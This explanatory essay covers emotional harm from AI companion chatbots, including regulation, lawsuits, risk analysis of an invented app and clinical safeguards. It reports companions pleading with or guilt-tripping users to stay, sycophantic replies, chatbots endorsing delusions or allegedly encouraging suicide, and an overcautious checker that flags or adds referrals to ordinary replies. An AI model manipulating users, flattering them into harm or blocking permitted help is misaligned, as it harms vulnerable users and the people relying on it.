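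The FTC could already challenge a companion that begs users to stay, under its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A company would reply that users can close the app, which is a good answer for most adults after one chat but a weaker one for someone who has talked to the companion every day for a year. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Saying "I need you" might be deceptive if many users believed it, but perhaps not if they understood it as fiction.

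### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has gone furthest in treating dependence as a safety problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The final measures bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, whereas the draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent.

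The draft barred companies from designing products to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in when they found extreme emotion or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the system had to remind the user to take a break. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation. The draft also required companions to let users leave when they asked to, which addresses the goodbye problem more directly than most Western laws do.

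A duty to detect dependence has a serious drawback, because the company has to monitor intimate conversations to find it. Monitoring may also fail to detect it. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested missed the only message in their data about compulsive return. A rule about letting users leave requires much less surveillance, because the user has already said they want to go.

### Garcia and Raine

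Two lawsuits have shaped the public debate, but neither has established that a chatbot caused a death.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that the product's design was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims based on the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, because a judge assumes they are at this point in a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the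 terms.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Goutbeek describes it as the first wrongful death suit against the company and counts at least seven later suits related to suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam and encouraged him in their last exchange. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. The case still rests on allegations. Even if the family can prove from the chat logs what ChatGPT wrote, they also have to show that a defect or a lack of care contributed to his death.

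The distinction between an app's design and its ideas is the most useful part of the Garcia ruling for other companies. Claims that an app lacked age checks or kept a distressed child talking concern design, while a claim that a character expressed a dark view of life is closer to a claim about speech. This distinction is hard to maintain for a language model, because its design consists largely of choices about what it is likely to say. Other courts may draw the line elsewhere, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

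### Does it help to say that the companion is an AI?

Critics of disclosure rules argue that the rules tell users what they already know. Namvarpour and colleagues found that people who know they are talking to an AI sometimes still feel guilty. A notice that says "This is an AI" does not address the suggestion that the companion will suffer if the user leaves.

The notice may also fail to help the users in most danger. Morrin and colleagues found that nearly half of the people with delusions in their reports believed that an AI was conscious. These people already knew it was an AI. A more relevant notice would say that the company has no good evidence that its chatbot has feelings, though someone with a firm delusion might dismiss that too.

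Timing is another weakness. According to Goutbeek, the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on the service, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would never reach someone with average habits. More frequent reminders could reach more people, but the Commission warns that people stop noticing them. A reminder during a crisis could also feel like a rejection, so companies should test the wording with distressed users before showing it to everyone.

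There is still a reasonable case for disclosure because it costs little, regulators can check it easily, and it helps people who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI, such as a child or someone speaking to a realistic voice. But disclosure is not sufficient. The Commission says that complying with the disclosure rule does not make a system lawful, and that manipulative effects may persist despite a notice.

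A notice that explained the tactic, like the interface Smith and colleagues tested, would probably do more, but none of the companion laws discussed here requires anything so specific. Such a rule would also be odd, because a company that can detect its companion's guilt trips well enough to label them could usually remove them instead.

### Restricting speech and removing support

In the United States, the rules with the least psychological effect are often the easiest to defend in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, courts have been fairly lenient towards laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. They are much stricter about laws that restrict speech because of its content. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A ban on romantic or emotional chatbots could face a similar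 challenge, particularly if it applied to adults who had chosen a jealous or melancholy character.

Narrow rules about conduct seem easier to justify. A law that requires a companion to let users leave when they say goodbye still leaves them free to discuss anything they like. Users also lose very little, since a companion can be friendly without pleading with them to stay, as Flourish was. Adults who want a possessive character could ask for an exception, as long as they could easily switch it off.

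Broad bans can also remove support that helps people. Illinois's law makes it hard to offer the public a tool like Therabot as therapy, even though Therabot reduced symptoms of depression in a randomised trial. A companion with no such evidence can stay available if it never claims to treat anyone. Supporters of the law can point out that a licensed therapist answers to a regulator and can lose the right to practise. This is a good reason to require professional responsibility for AI therapy, but lawmakers could do that and still let a tested chatbot talk to patients under supervision.

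For teenagers, the main dispute is whether to set a minimum age. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents agree (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Galissaire (2026) explains in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the Commission's KIDS Act proposes a minimum age for social media but treats chatbots differently. She reports a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

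Parental consent is weak protection when parents don't know what their children use. An age limit that covered only dedicated companions could send teenagers to general assistants, which many already have for homework. Extending the limit to those assistants would close that gap but also take away a study tool. The KIDS Act's approach of changing how chatbots behave with minors avoids this trade-off, if regulators can specify the behaviours.

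## How to include emotional effects in a risk analysis

A law can ban particular behaviours, but a company still has to work out which harms its AI companion might cause, how likely they are, and what would reduce them. Engineers have long used risk analysis to do this for physical injuries. The same steps work for emotional effects, although the estimates are rougher.

Osprey is an imaginary app with 1 million weekly users, who chat with an AI friend or romantic partner that remembers them. The terms of service require users to be adults. Chat is free up to a daily limit, which subscribers can exceed. Anyone who stays away for a day gets a message from their companion. Osprey's maker rents its language model from a larger company. The figures for Osprey below are invented unless they come from a named source.

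### Harms and the people exposed to them

Osprey's maker should begin with a broad list of harms, because a team that thinks only about emergencies will overlook slower damage. Knox and colleagues provide a useful checklist that includes lower emotional well-being, less autonomy, poorer human relationships, deception, lost time or money, and death. For each item, the team asks which of Osprey's features could cause it and whom it could affect.

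| What could go wrong | Who is most exposed | Likelihood | Severity | Duration | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading at goodnight costs users sleep | People who chat in bed | Common | Low | Days | Yes |
| Evenings with the companion replace evenings with friends | People who are shy, bereaved or new in town | Unknown | Moderate | Months or years | Partly, since friends may drift away |
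| The companion endorses a delusion or a manic plan | People with psychosis or bipolar disorder | Rare | High | Weeks or months | Partly, since savings or a job may be gone |
| The companion mishandles a suicidal crisis | People in despair, including some with no diagnosis | Rare | Possibly fatal | Possibly permanent | Not if someone dies |
| The maker changes or closes the app | Attached, long-standing users | Near certain eventually | Low to moderate | Weeks, perhaps longer | Mostly |

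Vulnerability changes over time, so a questionnaire at sign-up is not enough. A man who joined for fun in January may lose his wife in March. The team should also count teenagers who lied about their age, even if the terms of service exclude them.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk analysts often score a hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies this "hazard risk index" to AI, but leaves open how to estimate the probabilities, which requires social science as well as machine learning.

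Multiplying severity by the number of people affected can also hide important differences. Suppose lost sleep has a severity of 1 and affects 50,000 Osprey users a year, while death has a severity of 10,000 and affects five. Both risks score 50,000, but users can recover from lost sleep. The table therefore keeps duration and reversibility separate. The figure of 10,000 is also a moral judgement, which is easy to forget once it is in a spreadsheet.

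Some formulas include more factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's method, which multiplies three factors: how often a hazard occurs, how long it lasts and how suddenly it starts, and how hard it is to detect and predict. Sudden, permanent and unpredictable hazards get the highest scores. The method works badly for the gradual loss of friends, which would score low for suddenness even though its slowness is part of the danger. A high score for being hard to detect could compensate, but only if someone at the company had already thought of the problem.

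Likelihood is easier to estimate in stages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If Osprey's users are similar, 700 of them show such signs each week. If the companion reinforces a false belief in 10% of those users, and 10% of that group become more ill as a result, Osprey would make seven people worse each week.

But nobody knows the last two percentages. If each could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the result ranges from about one person every 14 weeks to 63 people every week. Tests with simulated patients, such as SIM-VAIL, can narrow the range for the first of these percentages, but narrowing the second requires research on real patients. The first number in the calculation is also uncertain, because a companion app may attract more vulnerable people than ChatGPT does.

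### What users would otherwise do

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a person's situation both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. If Osprey's companion begs a user to stay, the second comparison means the app's maker cannot excuse this by saying that she would otherwise have spent the evening alone, since the app could have kept her company without begging.

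The first comparison matters most when a company considers taking support away. The World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas (PAHO) reports in *New WHO guidance calls for urgent transformation of mental health policies* that most people with mental health conditions have no access to effective prevention or treatment.

Suppose 1,000 Osprey users discuss depression with their companion each week, and the maker considers blocking the subject. After a block, 100 of them might see a professional, 200 might talk to a friend, and 700 might tell nobody. If treatment is five points better for a user than talking to the companion, talking to a friend is about equally good, and telling nobody is one point worse, the block gains 500 points and loses 700, a net loss of 200. A companion that suggested treatment but kept listening might get much of the gain without the loss. The result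 would change if the companion were making depressed users worse, so the maker has to test whether it does before relying on this argument.

Benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as harms. The maker can count relief after a conversation, which experiments support, but should not count a lasting fall in loneliness, which most trials of several weeks have not found. It should also report benefits and harms separately for each group, because a slight improvement in mood for 100,000 people does not compensate the family of someone who died.

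### Harm that builds up slowly

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade its reply. Suppose an Osprey user complains that her friends are hard work, and the companion answers, "You can always talk to me instead." A grader might reasonably pass this reply, but if the user hears something similar on 60 evenings, she may stop answering her friends' messages.

Longer tests are better at catching supportive replies that do harm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used five simulated personas in high-risk situations and found that harm came more often from supportive replies than from hostile ones. The study labelled replies only as harmful or not, so it does not show how severe the failures were.

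Small risks also add up. Suppose each evening's chat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading a user to drop a friend. A test of 100 chats would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But over a year of daily use, a user would have about a 31% chance of dropping a friend at least once, if the risk on each evening is independent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses part of this problem. A request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside what the user said in an earlier conversation. OpenAI reports that its new methods improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so the figure does not show how often the model still fails. The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not identify the user who is losing her friends.

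Osprey's maker could track slower harms with four kinds of indicator.

| Indicator | What the maker could measure | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated patterns | The same request for reassurance on many different days | A long story or hobby also involves repetition |
| Displaced relationships | Survey answers about time with friends and cancelled plans | People also see less of friends when they move or fall ill |
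| Functioning | Sleep, work, study and unpaid bills | A night-shift worker may chat at 3 a.m. without losing sleep |
| Difficulty stopping | Failed attempts to cut down, and repeated deletion and reinstallation | Some people reinstall an app because of a technical fault |

The maker should track these indicators over months, because Nguyen and colleagues found that signs of relational risk appear only intermittently within conversations. It should also survey users, because they may never tell the companion that they have stopped seeing people. A comparison group would help separate Osprey's effects from those of other influences, such as a lonely winter. For example, the maker could switch off the "come back" messages for a random half of users and compare the two halves three months later.

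User ratings are a poor substitute for these indicators. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a higher share of positive ratings than the average for all rated conversations.

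### How many people may be at risk

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are still the best-known baseline. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time, as Platformer did for psychosis and mania.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
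| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The three groups overlap, so adding their shares to get 0.37% of users would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its definitions and methods improved.

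Newer figures from OpenAI are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new prevalence estimates. Hopkins and colleagues were still citing the 2025 suicide figure in November 2026. If the rate had stayed at 0.15%, it would mean at least 1.35 million people a week, but it may well have changed as the model and its users changed.

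Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. This figure is more relevant to Osprey than the overall rate, which includes many programming conversations.

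These figures are percentages of conversations, while OpenAI's are percentages of users. Suppose every Claude user had ten conversations a week. Then 0.076% of conversations going wrong could mean anything from 0.076% of users, if all ten went wrong for each affected user, to 0.76%, if only one did. These figures also mostly describe potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to report it.

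### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose Osprey's maker builds a detector for suicidal planning, and 1,500 of Osprey's 1 million users (0.15%) show signs of such planning. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of these users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves 99% of the other users unflagged.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
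| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of the users who are not at risk, but there are so many of these users that most flags are false. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

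Catching every real case would barely raise the share of correct flags, to about 13%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to 57%, but in practice a stricter detector usually misses more people at risk. A second check on the flagged users would also remove many false alarms, but fewer if both checks make the same mistakes, as they might with a crime novelist's chats.

The same arithmetic makes prevalence hard to estimate. This detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate. Statisticians can correct for that if they know the detector's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly change the result. If the specificity were really 99.1% and the maker assumed 99%, it would estimate a prevalence of about 0.04% instead of 0.15%. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on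 a four-level scale. A detector could meet that standard and still be wrong about most of the few cases it rates as severe.

### What to do with a flag

With 7.4 false alarms for each real case, a response does more good than harm only if it helps someone at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts someone who is not. Kindly asking whether the user is safe and giving the number of a crisis line both easily meet this test. Locking the account or sending the police to the user's home would need much stronger evidence, because both can frighten people or cut them off from support. Osprey should therefore start with a gentle response and escalate only if the user's answers justify it.

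Human review can reduce mistakes, but it is expensive. If each flag takes ten minutes, 11,335 flags a week would occupy 47 full-time reviewers. With the same detector, a service with 900 million users would get about 10 million flags a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

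Review also reduces users' privacy. Each week, a stranger could read some of the most intimate conversations of 9,985 people who are not at risk. If the false alarms fell on random users every week, about 41% of users would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. The real share would probably be lower because some users, such as novelists, would set off the detector repeatedly, but those users would lose more privacy. People who expect to be watched may also stop confiding in anyone.

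The maker can reduce this drawback by collecting less data. It needs only totals to find out whether a problem is growing. Sharma and colleagues obtained theirs with automated summaries of groups of conversations, and did not look at individual users' data without permission. Helping a particular person requires more information. OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, keeps them for a limited time, and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. A wrong note about suicidal intent could affect how the chatbot treats someone in later conversations, which is a good reason for the summaries to expire.

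### Choosing controls and judging the remaining risk

The best controls for Osprey apply to every user, so the maker does not need to identify who is lonely or short of sleep. The maker can stop the daily "come back" messages, make companions accept every goodbye, and improve how the model responds to delusions. These changes avoid the false-alarm problem, and most users would lose very little.

Other controls can let users decide in advance. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes adapting the advance directive, a document in which people who have repeated mental health crises say how they want to be treated during one. An Osprey user could name a sister for the companion to mention when she feels low, or a friend for the app to alert in an emergency. This is less intrusive than having the company choose for her. She should be able to change these choices later, for example if she falls out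 with her sister. The approach will not help people who skip the settings page.

Some controls can do harm. If Osprey suspended romantic chat for attached users, it might cause the grief it was trying to prevent. Do and colleagues suggest assessing beforehand how much of the relationship such a change interrupts, how vulnerable the affected users are, how poorly the company communicates the change, and how little help it offers with the transition. Osprey could therefore phase in the change, explain it early and let users keep their chats.

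The maker then has to judge how much risk remains. Even if Osprey handles all 300 simulated crises correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. With 1,500 users a week showing signs of suicidal planning, that would be 15 failures a week. Real users may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones, because they may hide their plans or joke about them.

Controls can fail after launch as well. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's alerts for parents had not worked properly. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which protections for teenagers did not work as promised. Osprey's maker should therefore credit only controls it has tested in the live product.

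On these invented figures, the maker could reasonably accept the remaining risk to sleep once the pleading has stopped. It should treat the risk to friendships as unknown, pay for a study of it, and meanwhile remove features that encourage users to choose the companion over other people. If it were planning a more intimate voice mode, it should wait for better evidence about crises. It should also decide what counts as acceptable before seeing the results, because a company that has already committed to a launch will be tempted to accept 15 failures a week.

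### When to repeat the analysis

A risk analysis goes out of date whenever the product or its users change. Osprey's maker should repeat it before switching to a new language model, extending the companion's memory, or advertising to a new group such as students. A death, a near miss or a serious incident at a rival should also prompt a review.

Slower changes need numerical triggers agreed in advance, because otherwise someone can always suggest waiting another month. Suppose the maker surveys 5,000 users a month, and the share who have tried and failed to cut down rises from 2% to 3%. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, so it could trigger a review within two weeks.

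OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why monitoring matters. The company acknowledged that it had not caught the problems with its sycophantic April 2025 update before launch. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The same investigation, also carried by MIT Media Lab, reports that safety researchers proposed suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study behind the proposal was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Those doubts may have been fair, but a break reminder needs less evidence than a ban because it is inexpensive and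 easy to withdraw. Osprey's maker should give one person the authority to introduce such measures while the research continues.

### The WHO workshop's recommendations

On 29 January 2026, more than 30 experts met at an online workshop that the Delft Digital Ethics Centre held with the World Health Organization's support. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) lists three recommendations:

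1. Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI, including tools that nobody designed for mental health.
2. Impact assessments and monitoring should include mental health. They should cover the wider conditions that affect health, short-term clinical measures, and long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
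3. Developers of AI tools for mental health support should design them together with mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people. The tools should use the best available evidence and suit the user's culture, language and circumstances.

The second recommendation would change Osprey's analysis the most, because it calls for measuring long-term outcomes, which a test of replies cannot do. One participant called for independent investment in testing these effects, which would help because Osprey's maker has a financial reason not to look closely for dependence. Hopkins and colleagues similarly want public reporting of harms after release, modelled on systems that track the side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a new problem quickly, but they cannot show how common it is, because many people who are harmed never report it.

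### How existing frameworks treat these effects

Large AI developers already follow risk frameworks, but most were written to address catastrophes. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most capable models. Those who choose to follow it identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if not. They reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner after serious incidents or near misses that suggest the risks have become unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the code. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include emotional dependence.

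Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. Its researchers run experiments with people to measure how often a model tries to manipulate them and how well it succeeds.

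OpenAI's baseline tests are the closest to Osprey's problems. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

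| | EU code | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's baseline tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harmful manipulation and other large-scale risks | Misuse of a model's manipulative abilities | Poor replies to emotionally reliant or unwell users |
| Main evidence | Model tests, incidents and monitoring | Experiments with people | Difficult test conversations |
| Gap for an app like Osprey | Covers models, not the apps built on them | Dependence can arise without misuse | Does not measure users' lives |

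Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most fundamental gap, because it treats manipulation as something a malicious person does with a model. No such person is involved when an Osprey companion learns to plead because pleading brings users back. Google may also judge a model's added risk to be low if similar models with few safeguards are already available. That is reasonable for information a criminal could easily get elsewhere. For companions, it would let every company excuse its clingy product by pointing to the others, even though a lonely user may become attached to whichever one she downloads.

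OpenAI's tests avoid both problems, but they measure only the model's responses. A model could score 97% even if its users saw less of their friends every month. The announcement also gives no minimum score for release, so OpenAI could still launch a model that did badly.

### Are emotional effects too subjective to measure?

A risk analysis can include loneliness and attachment, although some people consider them too subjective. Doctors measure pain and depression largely by asking patients, and use the answers to decide which treatments work. Individual answers are noisy, but in a large randomised trial most of the noise affects both groups alike, so researchers can still detect a difference between them, as Kirk and colleagues did in how understood users felt.

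Many relevant outcomes are also fairly objective. Osprey's maker can count how often people return within a minute of saying goodbye, and with users' consent it can record how long they sleep. These measures help check self-reports, since someone who sleeps four hours a night may still say that the app has improved their life.

The objection is stronger when it concerns definitions and values. A company can choose a narrow definition of overreliance to make the problem look small. It should publish its definition, keep it fixed when comparing years, and report the results under a broader one. Google's framework states that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, which is better than presenting a score of 37 out of 64 as an exact measurement.

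Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for stronger evidence can leave people exposed to harm. If Osprey's maker leaves lost friendships out of its table because it cannot estimate them, its analysis will in effect count them as zero. A wide range would be more accurate. Better measurement can narrow the range, but it cannot settle whether a month of guilt is worse than a month of loneliness. Users should have a say in that judgement, along with the clinicians and the company.

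## What mental health professionals do in design and monitoring

Some psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians advise the companies that build chatbots, and many more meet the users as patients. The argument for involving them in design and monitoring goes roughly like this:

1. People tell chatbots about clinical problems, such as suicidal thoughts and compulsions.
2. The signs of danger can be indirect, so someone without training may miss them.
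3. Replies that please users can harm them, so user ratings will not reveal every bad reply.
4. Clinicians have practice with personal boundaries, dependence and referral.
5. Companies should therefore involve clinicians in designing and monitoring companions.

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a 2026 survey of more than 1,200 licensed US psychologists. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% reported that their patients were using AI. That is the share of psychologists, so one with forty patients could answer yes because of a single patient. The survey also misses people who have no therapist. Some people tell a chatbot what they hide from a clinician. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg,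 a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

The second premise is also true, but it supports less than it seems to. A question about how many tablets are safe may come from a careful parent or from someone planning an overdose. Clinicians learn what to ask next, but they can normally also draw on the person's face, tone of voice and medical history. Even then, they cannot reliably predict suicide. A 2017 review of 50 years of research, led by the psychologist Joseph Franklin, found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

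Experiments on sycophancy support the third premise, since participants trusted and preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a conflict. Someone other than the user therefore has to judge the replies. That person doesn't always need to be a clinician, because most people know not to praise a friend for staying awake three nights in a row. Clinical knowledge matters more when a reply is harmful only because of a particular condition, such as repeated reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

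The fourth premise is much stronger for patients than for chatbots. A therapist may see someone for an hour a week, which is poor preparation for designing something that answers a million people at any hour. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) reports that many clinicians were curious about patients' AI use but failed to ask basic questions about how much patients used it and in what pattern.

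The premises justify giving clinicians a role, but not leaving everything to them. The argument also depends on the premise that companies will act on what clinicians tell them.

### Ben-Zion's proposal

*Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (Ben-Zion, 2025), a one-page comment in *Nature*, is one of the best-known calls for clinical involvement. Ben-Zion, a neuroscientist who studies stress, had seen how easily people react to emotional cues they know are artificial. Study participants show measurable bodily responses to videos of computer-generated avatars that look sad or afraid.

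He proposed that chatbots keep reminding users that they are not human, flag language that suggests serious distress, and observe limits on emotional intimacy and on discussing suicide. He also proposed that companies have clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction audit their systems.

His own observation adds to the doubts that reminders have much effect. The limit on discussing suicide could also do harm if a company applied it crudely. A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would have ended the only conversation in which Rottenberg was disclosing her thoughts, although it should have tried to involve another person. The audits seem the most useful of the four, if the auditors can see real conversations and publish what they find.

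### Turning clinical judgement into rules

OpenAI staff write detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and define good and bad replies, and outside experts review the definitions. Clinicians have also written ideal replies to difficult prompts, analysed and rated the replies of different models, and advised on the general approach. Developers can use the guides and ideal replies to train and test models.

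Writing an ideal reply forces people to make choices that a general principle leaves open. OpenAI's sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts states that no outside force can do this. It offers a grounding exercise, suggests contacting a professional or a trusted friend, and ends with "Let's keep talking". One clinician might approve of that ending because it keeps a terrified person calm, while another might worry that it gives the person a reason to stay in the chat instead of calling someone.

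In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) let clinicians decide the rules that a computer enforces. The research team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them.

| Check | When it applies | What the reply must do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The user seems to be in crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm | Include a recognised resource, such as the 988 crisis line |
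| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher | Suggest a licensed medical or mental health professional |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine | Give no dose and no instructions for taking it |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating | Give no numerical target and do not endorse the behaviour, though it may validate the feeling |

Suppose a user writes that she has cut herself again and feels calmer, and the chatbot drafts a kind reply that mentions no crisis line. A language model reads the exchange and answers fifteen factual questions, such as whether it concerns self-harm. A text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the number 988 or 911. The program then applies the clinicians' rules to these answers, finds that the draft breaks the first rule, and sends a fallback message instead. Anyone who disagrees can see which rule and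 which facts led to the decision.

The clinicians had to settle questions that the guidelines had left vague. While labelling examples, they came across a case of self-injury that raised the question of whether the crisis rule should cover people who injure themselves to cope with a feeling, without wanting to die. One clinician decided in writing that it should, but that disordered eating should not trigger the rule. The team added this decision to the rules and used software to prove that the exception for disordered eating held for every possible combination of facts.

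For comparison, Lyu and colleagues gave the same rules to a language model and had it judge replies directly. The model flagged 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, although all 65 already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the resource was there, it detected it in 54 of those 55. Breaking a judgement into small factual questions can therefore prevent some errors like this, but it did not make the system more accurate overall. Among 81 messages that the clinicians thought needed no crisis resource, the rule-based system raised a false alarm on 39, compared with 23 for the direct judge. Each method missed two of the 13 real violations.

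Even when clinicians set the rules, the wording of the questions put to the language model can make a system overcautious. The team tested the system on 500 health-related prompts from a benchmark designed to reveal excessive caution. After it revised the rules and reworded the questions, the share of replies that the system blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Hardly any of this increase came from the clinicians' decisions. The new wording for acute distress left the language model unable to give a usable answer in 56 cases, and the system blocked all of them because it treats anything uncertain as dangerous.

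Lyu and colleagues showed the clinicians the drawbacks of this cautious setting, and both chose to keep it. Under it, the system added a line recommending professional help to another 364 of the 500 replies, nearly always because it could not determine how distressed or impaired the user was. It left only 56 replies unchanged.

This is good evidence for the objection that clinical involvement can medicalise ordinary life. If a chatbot recommends a therapist every time someone has a bad day, people may learn to ignore the recommendation, even when they need it. They may also come to see normal sadness as a symptom. The objection is weaker against a narrow rule, such as never giving a dose for a named medicine. Companies should test any rule on people who are merely sad, curious or writing a novel, and give the clinicians the results before they settle on a threshold.

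Lyu and colleagues say their system is not ready for users. It reads only one message and reply at a time, so it would miss a danger that builds over several messages. The two clinicians belonged to the research team, and when they disagreed, the more experienced one's view usually prevailed, so other clinicians might have written different rules.

### Reviewing conversations and incidents

After a launch, people must review the conversations that automated systems flag. OpenAI said in 2025 that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban those users' accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a different process for adults who may be a danger to themselves. Adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver in advance, and OpenAI may alert that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers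 detect a serious concern.

OpenAI says that the first team is trained in its usage policies and calls the second group "trained reviewers", but it does not describe either as clinicians. This may be reasonable, because most flags are false alarms and few clinicians are free to read them. Lyu and colleagues' system would have sent 431 of the 500 conversations to a person if it had referred every uncertain case. Clinicians can do more good by writing the reviewers' instructions, taking the hardest cases, and checking a random sample of the rest. The sample should include conversations that nobody flagged, so that clinicians can find what the system misses.

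Even a well-trained team of reviewers may be too small and too slow. OpenAI's overstretched reviewers read the darkest chats too late to help, according to the headline of a Pulitzer Center article. A later review can improve the rules but can't help someone in immediate danger, so urgent help has to come from the chatbot's own reply, a crisis line or someone nearby.

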